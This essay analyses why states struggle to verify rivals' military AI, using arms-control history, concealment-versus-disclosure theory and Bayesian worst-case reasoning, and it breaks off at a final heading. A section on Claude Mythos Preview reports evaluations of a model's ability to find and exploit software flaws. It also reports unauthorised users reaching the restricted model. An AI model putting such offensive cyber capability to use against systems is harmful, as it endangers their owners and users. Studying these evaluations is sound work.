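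Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it asked to inspect both missile and space facilities, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known bases. Washington stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 US intelligence estimate in which analysts distinguished missiles from space rockets by their design and launch facilities.

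Space technology moved in the opposite direction, with civilian and military uses becoming harder to tell apart. Early satellites had few uses and were easy to identify, but by the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the shuttle civilian but struggled to find a way for Moscow to verify that. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian activities in space. Bad relations cannot fully explain these failures, because the same two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles in June 1979, while the first talks on anti-satellite weapons were making no progress.

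Nuclear plants also look much the same whether they make reactor fuel or material for bombs, but an inspector inside one learns very little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear companies, but they raised no concern about the rest of their defences. They also saw that inspections would help show Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on ordinary intelligence work instead of inspectors, because heavy guns and armour made a battleship easy to identify while it was still in the shipyard.

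Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. Some moved between the theory's categories over time, so the study counted 29 episodes. Five fell in the category they call the "dead zone": cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no verification system. Of the other 24 episodes, 21 produced agreements.

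The contrast is large, but five episodes is a small sample, and the data set records no attempt to limit motor vehicles. Victors imposed three of the 21 agreements on defeated countries. Vaynman and Volpe also did their own scoring of the technologies, presumably knowing how the negotiations had turned out. The archives on anti-satellite weapons are stronger evidence, because officials at the time named verification as the obstacle.

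### How AI fits the theory

AI is not in the data set. The rules for including a technology leave out anything that only improves other weapons, as AI often does. Vaynman and Volpe predict in their conclusion that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect software to hide the signs of a military purpose, and states to keep inspectors away from software that could reveal a lot about other weapons and products.

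This is reasonable for AI as a whole, but a single narrow system may belong in a different category. A model that recognises the sounds of particular submarines has hardly any civilian use, so an inspector who saw it running would know its purpose. The navy would probably still refuse the inspection, because examining the model could reveal what the navy's sensors can hear. That would put the model in the same category as warships, although, unlike a warship, it cannot be recognised from a distance.

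Distinguishability also changes as a system develops. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) examines this for foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, divides their development into four stages: inputs, model capabilities, use cases and deployment.

Inputs reveal the least about a model's purpose, since the same chips can be used for climate simulation or war planning. The most informative input may be the data for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to a particular task. Labelled recordings of submarines, for example, would be hard to explain as data for a civilian project such as a wind farm. But fine-tuning takes little compute, so a state can delay it, and outsiders rarely see the data.

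The more general a model is, the harder its capabilities are to classify as civilian or military. A model that answers customers' questions can also sort intelligence reports, and one that helps doctors with diagnoses might help medics on a battlefield.

Military uses of AI are easier to tell from civilian ones when they involve military hardware, which Hickey rates as highly distinguishable, than when they involve only software, which he rates as moderately distinguishable. A program that plans deliveries for a supermarket chain could plan ammunition deliveries with fairly small changes, and the computers running it would look the same.

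At deployment, much depends on how far civilian progress carries over to the armed forces. Hickey expresses this as the ratio y/x, where x is the percentage improvement in civilian capabilities and y is the resulting percentage improvement in military capabilities. At a ratio of 0.1, a 50% civilian improvement produces only a 5% military one, which gives a rival little to fear, but as the ratio approaches 1, military capabilities improve almost as much as civilian ones. There is no common unit for measuring x and y, so the ratio is useful mainly for thinking about the problem. Hickey judged it to be low in July 2024, because models were too unreliable for many military jobs and armed forces had to test them and retrain their staff. That judgment is out of date because models have improved greatly since then.

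### Are narrow systems easier to read?

Hickey argues that general models are easier to repurpose than narrow ones. The software in a self-driving car can handle roads and little else, which limits the harm anyone can do with it. Hickey also cites Aegis, an American missile defence system that uses narrow software. It can stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. According to Hickey, this limitation helped the United States show Russia in 2009 that it was defending against Iran. If the argument is right, outsiders should find it easier to tell what some narrow systems can be used for than to tell the same about general ones.

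The argument works when someone wants to move a model to a different task, but fails when the civilian and military tasks are the same. Defense One (2025) describes drones and sensor software from the Chinese company JOUAV that a civilian crew could use on a fishing boat to spot other ships well beyond the horizon, even at night or in bad weather. A navy could use the software without retraining it, because finding a ship is much the same task for a navy as for a fishing crew.

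Hickey's examples are weaker than they look. Aegis's limits come largely from its missiles, and Hickey accepts that using it for long-range attacks would probably require new hardware. It is therefore better evidence that outsiders can judge the capabilities of missiles than those of narrow software. Hickey also points out that drones use different models from chatbots because they must navigate physical space with limited onboard computing power. But this does not distinguish a farmer's drone from an army's. Vaynman and Volpe put drones in the dead zone from 2006 onwards, as cheap commercial machines spread through both armies and industry.

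Outsiders can easily judge the purpose of a narrow system if its task has no civilian equivalent and they can see what the task is. Finding submarines has no civilian equivalent, but outsiders often cannot see that a model does this, because from outside a data centre it looks like any other model. Outsiders can test the skills of a general model on public sale, but they cannot tell what a rival's armed forces use those skills for.

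### Civilian suppliers in China and the United States

Good public evidence on civilian suppliers is rare, and the most detailed concerns China, where the government encourages civilian companies and universities to help modernise the armed forces. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024 for their paper *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They found 1,560 organisations that had won a contract and looked closely at the 338 that had won at least two.

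Of those 338 suppliers, 243 (72%) were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions, but the contracts were mostly small. Where the notices gave a value, these companies received $100.8 million, about a quarter of the total, compared with $242.9 million for state-owned companies and $43.4 million for research institutions.

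State-owned companies still dominate by contract value, but a worried outsider has reason to care more about the number of suppliers, because each is another place where military work may be going on and a specialised model can be cheap to train. Some of the contracts could be relevant to submarines. An institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences won one for algorithms that recognise magnetic anomalies, which can help a navy find a submarine or a mining company find ore. PIESAT, a private satellite-data company, won one for software to display and analyse data about the marine environment. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated as low risk for defence ties, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate.

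The sample leaves out classified contracts, which may well cover the most sensitive systems. The definition of AI is broad enough to include virtual-reality platforms and data collection, and about a quarter of the notices give no value. McFaul and colleagues also relied on what companies disclosed about their owners. The most successful private supplier, iFlytek Digital, reports no state ownership, but it has close ties to iFlytek, an AI company with links to the state's Academy of Sciences. The notices that state a value total $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars.

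General-purpose models have also moved from civilian to military use. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025), private companies have won most of the Chinese military's contracts for tools built on DeepSeek's models, which Chinese companies and public bodies also use widely. In 2024, Hickey had described military use of foundation models as very limited.

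A military that wants bids from unfamiliar companies has to give up some secrecy, because it must tell them what it needs. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) describes published requests that are strikingly explicit about sensitive space and cyber systems, and suggests that they were meant to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry. Relying on civilian suppliers can therefore reveal what the armed forces want, even though it makes it harder to know which companies do military work.

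The United States depends on civilian companies too. In July 2025, its Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which all sell general models to civilian customers. As a rough comparison, any one of these contracts, if fully spent, would be worth more than all the contracts of known value held by the 243 private Chinese companies, though the Chinese figure excludes secret work. A Chinese analyst still has as much reason as an American one to see the other country's AI companies as possible military suppliers.

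In 2026, the US Defense Department added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD to its list of companies it says support China's military. Asia Times called this a paradox, because both countries increasingly look to private companies for a military advantage.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union hid a weapons programme behind civilian biotechnology while telling its own scientists that the United States was doing much the same. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Sometime between 1969 and 1971, Soviet leaders decided to build a much larger programme of their own, based on genetic engineering. They still signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Britain's draft had included on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union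 removed them, as Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

The Soviet biological weapons programme used civilian industry as cover. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes Biopreparat, an organisation that looked civilian but reported to a military directorate. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein, so Biopreparat had a believable reason to run laboratories and factories. By Leitenberg's count, the whole programme had 40 to 50 facilities. Seven or eight standby production plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. The programme's secrecy began to break down only in 1989, when the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain.

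The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists in briefings that the Americans had never stopped working on biological weapons. In one version, the work had moved to universities and to chemical and biotechnology companies. In August 1972, the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial.

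Petrovsky was right that a disused weapons laboratory could not show whether the Americans had stopped, since he would have found the same thing if they had moved the work elsewhere. According to Leitenberg, Soviet intelligence apparently never found a place where the secret work could have been going on between 1971 and 1992. That should have counted for more than the state of the laboratory. If Soviet spies had a 10% chance each year of finding a real programme, 20 years without a discovery should have reduced an initial suspicion of 50% to about 11%.

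It is much less clear that this suspicion caused the Soviet buildup. The United States did give Moscow grounds for it, since the FBI and the US Army used a double agent until 1971 to feed Soviet intelligence a false story that the American programme had continued in secret after 1969. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, suggests that the deception may have reinforced a belief that Soviet officials already held. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas also thought that Soviet officials had probably increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing so.

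Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the American deception had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception, but they date from long after the decision. The Soviet programme had begun in 1928, and Petrovsky made his visit after the leadership had decided to expand it. Zilinskas also thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had given up its weapons.

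Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the existing programme, the available civilian cover and a military habit of copying Western technology. In his account, fear of American weapons was mainly an argument scientists used to get money. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind after decades of political interference, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up. He seems to have concluded that Soviet leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines, and he probably warned them that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons.

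The Soviet records of the decision to expand are still secret, and most of the scientists who later talked about the programme were not cleared to know why their leaders had approved it. There is good evidence that officials used the supposed American programme to justify their own, some evidence that it led them to make more anthrax, and only weak evidence that it caused the decision to expand.

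The suspicion could have influenced the decision even if few leaders fully believed it. Zilinskas notes that Soviet decision-makers would have found it hard to dispute reports of a continuing American programme, because the work might have been happening in any university or drug company. An official who wants money for military AI today can make a similar claim about a rival's technology companies, and colleagues who doubt it will find it just as hard to disprove.

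## Why states hide or reveal AI capabilities

A government could remove some of these doubts by showing its rivals what its systems can do. This might benefit it, because a rival that expects to lose a war is less likely to start one. But some military capabilities lose much of their value once a rival knows about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. They contrast a new tank, which still works after an enemy has heard of it, with an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles by hacking and electronic warfare. If North Korea's engineers knew which weaknesses the effort relied on, they could fix them.

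A state that keeps a capability secret cannot use it to deter rivals. If it claims without proof that it can find a rival's submarines, the rival will probably think it is bluffing. If it demonstrates the capability, it may help the rival design a countermeasure. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016, "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage," but officials must still decide which capabilities to reveal.

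### When revealing a secret pays

Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) that revealing them can sometimes benefit a state in a long peacetime competition. They expect a state to reveal a capability more readily if the state has or could develop a substitute, and if the rival's ability to counter the capability is in doubt.

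A simple inequality shows how the two conditions work together. Let V be what the capability would be worth in a war and B the political gain from revealing it. Let r be the added chance that the rival counters it because of the revelation, and s the share of V that the owner could recover by other means. Revealing then pays if

B > r(1 − s)V.

If r is 90% and the owner has no substitute, the expected loss is 90% of the capability's value. A substitute that recovers 90% of the value cuts the expected loss to 9%. If r is 10%, the expected loss is 10% even without a substitute. Either a good substitute or a low r can therefore be enough to keep the expected loss small.

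American decisions in the 1980s roughly fit this reasoning. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses the programme targeted fairly easily, and the United States kept it secret. But after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about it. This kind of interception was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures.

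Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which Long described in a 2021 *International Security* podcast interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. In the 1960s, the United States was good at tracking these submarines and kept this secret. Tracking gave Washington a warning of Soviet preparations for a major war that it could hardly get any other way, and officials thought the Soviet Union could easily respond if it found out. Then John Walker and his associates in the US Navy sold the secret to Moscow. The Soviet Union built missiles with a much longer range and moved its submarines closer to home, where its own forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover some of what it had lost.

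By the 1980s, American officials were confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build truly quiet submarines even if it knew why the old ones were easy to find. Navy chiefs began speaking openly to Congress about hunting Soviet submarines. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that American industrial power was too great to match.

The case supports the theory fairly well, because American policy changed when officials changed their minds about the Soviets' ability to respond. It is weaker evidence about what the revelations achieved. Long thinks they were fairly effective, but many other things influenced Soviet decisions in those years. Even the earlier retreat towards home waters had more than one cause. Holmes (2020) notes in *Article Review 145* that longer-range missiles also let the Soviet navy follow its longstanding preference for defence.

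Telling a rival that its submarines are easy to find may deter it from starting a war, but it also alerts the rival that its second-strike capability is in danger. The two conditions don't account for this drawback.

Revealing a capability may also spread it. A rival that learns what is possible may copy the capability as well as counter it, and so may countries that were not the intended audience. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange in which David Allison and Stephen Herzog respond to Green and Long, discusses these risks of technological diffusion. Diffusion adds another loss to the right-hand side of the inequality, and having a substitute does not reduce it. A state that can easily replace one hacking tool with another still loses if its announcement leads five other governments to build their own. The problem is likely to be serious for AI, because developers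 use similar methods and may need to know little more than that a capability is possible to reproduce it.

Long sees little use in revealing a clandestine capability during a crisis unless the state can make its political gains permanent, because otherwise the rival can back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Jensen (2024) sees more uses for revealing one. In the formal model in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a state in a crisis may reveal a new weapon in place of direct military pressure, to restrain a rival willing to take risks, or to make up for setbacks in another war. All three uses depend on the rival raising its estimate of the state's power when it sees the weapon. That is plausible for a missile that has just flown across an ocean, but less so for software whose effects the rival has to take on trust.

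A state can sometimes avoid choosing between secrecy and disclosure by revealing what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked and fed it false information about the technology. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

### An exploit, a sonar model and a drone swarm

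Green and Long's conditions give different answers for different kinds of AI.

An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Long uses it as an example of a capability that is easy to counter, because a defender may only have to change a few lines of code and send out an update. If an exploit is also a state's only way into an important network, the state should never mention it. But if the state has an AI model that finds flaws and writes exploits, it can run the model again to look for another flaw after a rival fixes one. The state therefore loses much less by admitting that it has the model than by showing what the model has found, although the admission may prompt the rival to search its own software.

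The choice is harder for a model that picks submarines out of sonar recordings. The rival needs years to build quieter submarines, which favours revealing the model. But it can change patrol routes or release decoys much sooner, and would do this better if it knew which sounds the model relied on. The owner might retrain the model to recognise the decoys, but only after recording enough of them. A navy that depends entirely on the model should therefore hide it, while one that can also follow the submarines with its own boats can risk hinting at its success.

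Software that coordinates a swarm of drones is more like Green and Long's tank. A hundred drones that arrive together are dangerous even if the defender expects them, and the defender may need years to buy enough air defences. A state that has such a swarm therefore has good reason to show it at exercises and parades. It would still hide details such as the radio links and how the drones behave when they lose contact, because a rival could use them to jam or mislead the swarm.

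### Silence and boasts

Outsiders see a skewed selection of a rival's AI. They are likely to see its drone swarms and unlikely to see its best exploits. A state with no hacking model has nothing to show, and a state with an excellent one may also show nothing, so silence about hacking should change a rival's estimate only slightly. Silence about drones is more informative. A state with a good swarm would normally want others to know about it, so a state's failure to ever show one is some evidence that it has none.

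Stealing a rival's war plans may not reveal much about its clandestine capabilities, because states hide these from many of their own officials. Green and Long report that many players in classified American war games have no access to the most secret programmes. One war-gamer called these secret capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players are told only to trust that they exist and will work. A spy among those players would learn that the United States was counting on something secret, but not how good it was. Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if secrecy prevents its users from practising with it under realistic conditions. The state that owns the weapon may then misjudge how well it works, too.

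Boasts are hard to interpret because bluffing can be useful. *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken 2020), a report for a Washington defence think tank, suggests that the United States might hint at capabilities that do not exist, such as a breakthrough that affects the balance between hiding and finding. It also suggests using poorly understood areas of science, and sees a possible advantage in making rivals worry about their nuclear deterrents so that they spend less on conventional forces. A false hint about an AI model that finds submarines would fit this advice. The report also warns American officials to be sceptical of Chinese and Russian capabilities that look too good to be true. Chinese and Russian officials can read the report too, and have good reason to apply the same warning to American claims.

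Officials believe some boasts more readily than others. According to Jensen, RAND researchers in 1987 described an American strategy of revealing capabilities to exploit deep Soviet fears of American technology. Such a claim is easier to believe because it matches what the listener already suspects. Appearances can also convince observers. Holmes recalls Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennas crowded on deck, looked more powerful than American ships that kept better missiles inside the hull.

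Interests inside a government probably also affect how it responds to a rival's claims. A navy that wants quieter submarines has a reason to quote a rival's claims about detecting them, while a finance ministry has a reason to call those claims propaganda. An announcement meant to deter may therefore do more to help one side of a budget dispute than to settle what the other government believes. A state that truthfully denies having a capability will also struggle to convince anyone, since a state hiding one would issue the same denial.

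### What Anthropic revealed about Mythos

Much doubt can remain about a model's capabilities even when its developer publishes a great deal, as with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Mythos is a general-purpose language model with a strong narrow capability in hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack. The skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, so a foreign agency looking for a dedicated hacking programme could have missed it.

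Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines remotely. In another test, they gave models flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

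Anthropic withheld the details of most of the software flaws it had found, because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. For some, it published a hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly write a different document that gives the same string, so once Anthropic releases the original, anyone can check that it existed in April. Until then, the hash proves only that Anthropic has some document. A state could use the same method to show that it held an exploit, but it would have to reveal the exploit to complete the proof.

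Anthropic's choice resembles the advice to reveal an effect and hide the mechanism, but Anthropic wanted the flaws fixed, whereas a state would normally want them to stay open. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before others built similar models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* points out that Anthropic did not name these organisations or their countries. A foreign government could not tell from this information which organisations were strengthening their defences and which might be learning to attack.

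By September, maintainers had repaired less than 1% of the flaws the project had found, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity. Repairing one flaw may take only a few lines of code, but people have to check and repair thousands of them. An exploit may therefore keep working for longer than Long's example suggests, even after everyone knows that models can find such flaws.

### What outsiders could confirm

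Some sceptics thought the restriction was part of the marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who found the claims overhyped, partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. Holding back a product costs its developer sales, which makes the warning somewhat more credible than words alone. But it also attracts attention, so the restriction could not settle whether the warning was marketing.

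Britain was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could conclude that Mythos was able to attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

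In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen tests, most of which measure the ability to write exploits, into a single index. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This confirmed a large advance in exploiting known flaws.

The review could not establish how much better Mythos was than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. In curl, heavily checked software that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

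Epoch AI also found that some early comparisons had used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos. That version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so testers who saw nothing special in it could have been right about the version they had. An intelligence agency that stole an unfinished copy could likewise underestimate the finished model.

The public tests of Mythos do not come close to showing a decisive capability. The political scientist Thomas Fraise argued in The Conversation that Mythos could ruin nuclear deterrence, but the tests did not cover anything like an isolated and defended nuclear command system. They also don't rule out a successful attack on one, which a government worried about its nuclear forces will notice.

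### Reactions in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, and a less restricted version called Mythos 5 to selected users. Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using either model. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers and restored them on 1 July, after the department lifted the controls.

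The order disrupted a leading American company, so foreign governments could reasonably take it as a sign that Washington believed the claims. But officials who were merely unsure what the models could do might have issued the same order. The order also cut off foreign testers for more than two weeks. Even when Fable 5 was on sale, hacking requests flagged by its safeguards were passed to a weaker model. A foreign agency that tested Fable 5 as an ordinary customer could therefore have measured the weaker model's skill instead.

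The best-documented Chinese reaction was a request for access. The New York Times reported in May that a member of a Chinese think tank had approached Anthropic at a conference in Singapore in April, and that the company had refused. American officials were almost certain that Beijing had approved the request, but the Chinese embassy in Washington denied that the government was involved. If the officials were right, Beijing took the claims seriously enough to want to check them, though it may not have believed them. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was planning a model that could match Mythos in size, but a company competing at the frontier would have commercial reasons to do that anyway.

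Chinese officials also had reason to see Mythos as more than a civilian product. Axios reported in April that the US National Security Agency, which carries out electronic espionage, was using the model even though the Defense Department had blacklisted Anthropic in an unrelated dispute. The agency might have been using it to protect American networks, attack foreign ones, or both.

Most of the other public reactions were defensive. Financial authorities in Britain, India, Japan and Australia held or planned talks about the threat to banks. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access. After European banks failed to get access to Mythos, the French company Mistral began developing its own model, a small example of secrecy encouraging diffusion.

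Restricting access to the model did not fully control it, either. Bloomberg News reported that a few unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, apparently using details from a data breach at another company. Chinese intelligence may have done the same undetected, so even American officials cannot be sure how much Beijing knows about the model.

### Models that stay inside the companies

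By the end of 2026, Mythos was no longer a good guide to the most powerful American models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies do so, foreign governments will not be able to test those models as customers.

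An independent evaluator can see a developer's internal data but may be unable to share it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

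That is a reasonable fear if technology spreads as easily as Allison and Herzog imply in their reply to Green and Long. But the estimate was published without the evidence a Chinese analyst would need to check it, and it reveals little about any particular military skill. Models that improve twice as fast at well-specified tasks might be getting much better at hacking, where success is easy to measure, and hardly any better at finding submarines.

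## How incomplete evidence becomes a worst-case estimate

A government that cannot test its rival's models still has to decide how much to spend on defending against them. For a model that finds submarines, officials need three things from their analysts but often settle for a single figure.

The most likely estimate is what analysts think the rival probably has, perhaps a model that gives patrol aircraft a little help. The worst case is the most dangerous system that the evidence does not rule out, perhaps one that can find every submarine at sea. The planning assumption is the threat the navy prepares for. It can sensibly be much worse than the most likely estimate, just as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down. Worst-case inference means treating the worst case as what the rival actually has.

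In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts repeats a story about a researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Each year worried colleagues predicted war, and he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right about 45 times by forecasting the most likely outcome, but a government that had planned on his forecasts would have been unready for both world wars.

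The worst case is also a poor guide because it gets worse the more analysts can imagine. If they assume the rival's AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, as Fearon complained some writers do, hardly any evidence could make the worst case less frightening.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a state that relies on missile submarines initially sees a 5% chance that its rival has a decisive detection system. If the system exists, there is a 90% chance that it leaves no trace for spies and satellites to find, and if it doesn't exist, there is never a trace. The state looks for traces and finds none.

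Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability as

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.045.

Finding no trace therefore lowers the probability that a rival has the system only from 5% to about 4.5%. Among 1,000 such rivals, 50 would have the system, and five of those would leave a trace. The other 995 would look the same from outside, and 45 of them would have the system.

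The state can buy a hedge, such as quieter submarines, for 10 units. If the rival has the system, the state expects to lose 1,000 without the hedge and 200 with it. The hedge saves 800 if the system exists and nothing if it does not, so at probability p it pays if

800p > 10, or p > 1.25%.

If there is a 4.5% chance that the system the state fears exists, the state's expected loss is about 45 without the hedge and 19 with it, including the hedge's price. The state should buy the hedge even though the system very probably doesn't exist.

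Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) describes leaders making roughly this calculation. He thought they tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, partly because they feel they are "playing it safe". But he added that correcting this tendency would not necessarily help them, since a small chance of trusting an enemy may do more harm than a larger chance of needless tension. Jervis counted the harm from that tension, which the example leaves out. If the hedge alarms the rival, the total loss from hedging is more than 10.

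The 5% starting figure is also a guess. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2014) asks how such subjective judgments can be useful when fallible people make them under political pressure. Here they can be useful without being precise, because the state only needs to know whether the probability is above 1.25%. Any starting figure above about 1.4% leads to the same decision, so an analyst who says 2% and one who says 20% can agree to buy the hedge. Analysts who say 1% and 2% will disagree, and for a secret programme nobody has a good way to tell which is right.

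### Choosing without probabilities

Officials who distrust probability estimates can use minimax regret, a rule that doesn't require them. An option's regret is how much worse its outcome is than that of the best choice the state could have made had it known the truth. They then choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

If the system exists, a state that has hedged loses 210 in total and a state that has not loses 1,000, so the regret from not hedging is 790. If the system does not exist, the hedge is wasted and the regret from hedging is 10. The rule favours hedging because 10 is less than 790.

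Minimax regret would give the same answer even if the system had a one-in-a-million chance of existing. That makes it a risky rule for a state with many possible threats, because analysts can always think of another disaster large enough to make a 10-unit hedge look worthwhile. The table below shows how the two methods differ as the assumed loss changes. The hedge always costs 10 units and prevents 80% of the loss.

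| Loss without the hedge | Loss with the hedge, before its price | Probability above which the hedge pays | Choice at 4.5% | Largest regret: no hedge against hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12.5% | Do not hedge | 70 against 10 |
| 300 | 60 | 4.2% | Hedge, but only just | 230 against 10 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.25% | Hedge | 790 against 10 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.125% | Hedge | 7,990 against 10 |

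When the loss is 100, the hedge costs more than it can be expected to save, yet minimax regret still favours it.

The assumed loss affects the decision far more than the search for evidence did. Finding nothing changed the probability by half a percentage point, while cutting the loss from 1,000 to 100 raises the threshold tenfold. The loss depends partly on what the rival would do with the system. Suppose the figure of 1,000 assumes the rival would certainly use it to attack or make threats. If officials think the chance of that is only one in ten, the expected loss falls to 100 and the hedge is no longer worth buying. Two officials who seem to disagree about the sonar may therefore disagree only about the rival's intentions.

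### When silence counts as evidence

If finding a trace of a rival's system would raise an analyst's estimate of the rival's capability, finding nothing has to lower it, at least slightly. If the analyst instead says that the lack of traces shows how well the rival hides its system, they are treating both possible results as evidence for the same conclusion.

As with the Soviet search for a secret American weapons programme, a long search that finds nothing should count for more than a short one. In the example, 14 yearly searches that found nothing would lower the probability that the rival has the system to about 1.2%, and the hedge would no longer be worthwhile. This assumes that the searches do not all miss the system for the same reason and that the rival does not build one in the meantime. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, because a rival could train a new model in a few weeks and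 keep it in the same well-guarded building as the last one.

Silence can be suspicious if an innocent rival would often leave some trace. Suppose that 30% of rivals without the system would still leave a misleading trace because their civilian ocean research looks military. Finding nothing would then raise the probability that a rival has the system from 5% to about 6.3%. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly concluded that they were working on a bomb. AI companies also stop publishing to protect their products, so a similar silence from them is weaker evidence of military work.

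A survey of Soviet military research from the early 1970s, which the CIA has since released, handled the problem well by acknowledging that significant programmes could be at an early stage without American analysts being able to identify them. This warned readers of the risk without suggesting that the programmes existed. An analysis from the Israeli think tank JISS adds that every assessment should also state what would disconfirm it. Analysts assessing a rival's detection model, for example, might say in advance that they would lower their estimate if the rival kept buying older submarine-hunting equipment.

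### How a precaution turns into a belief

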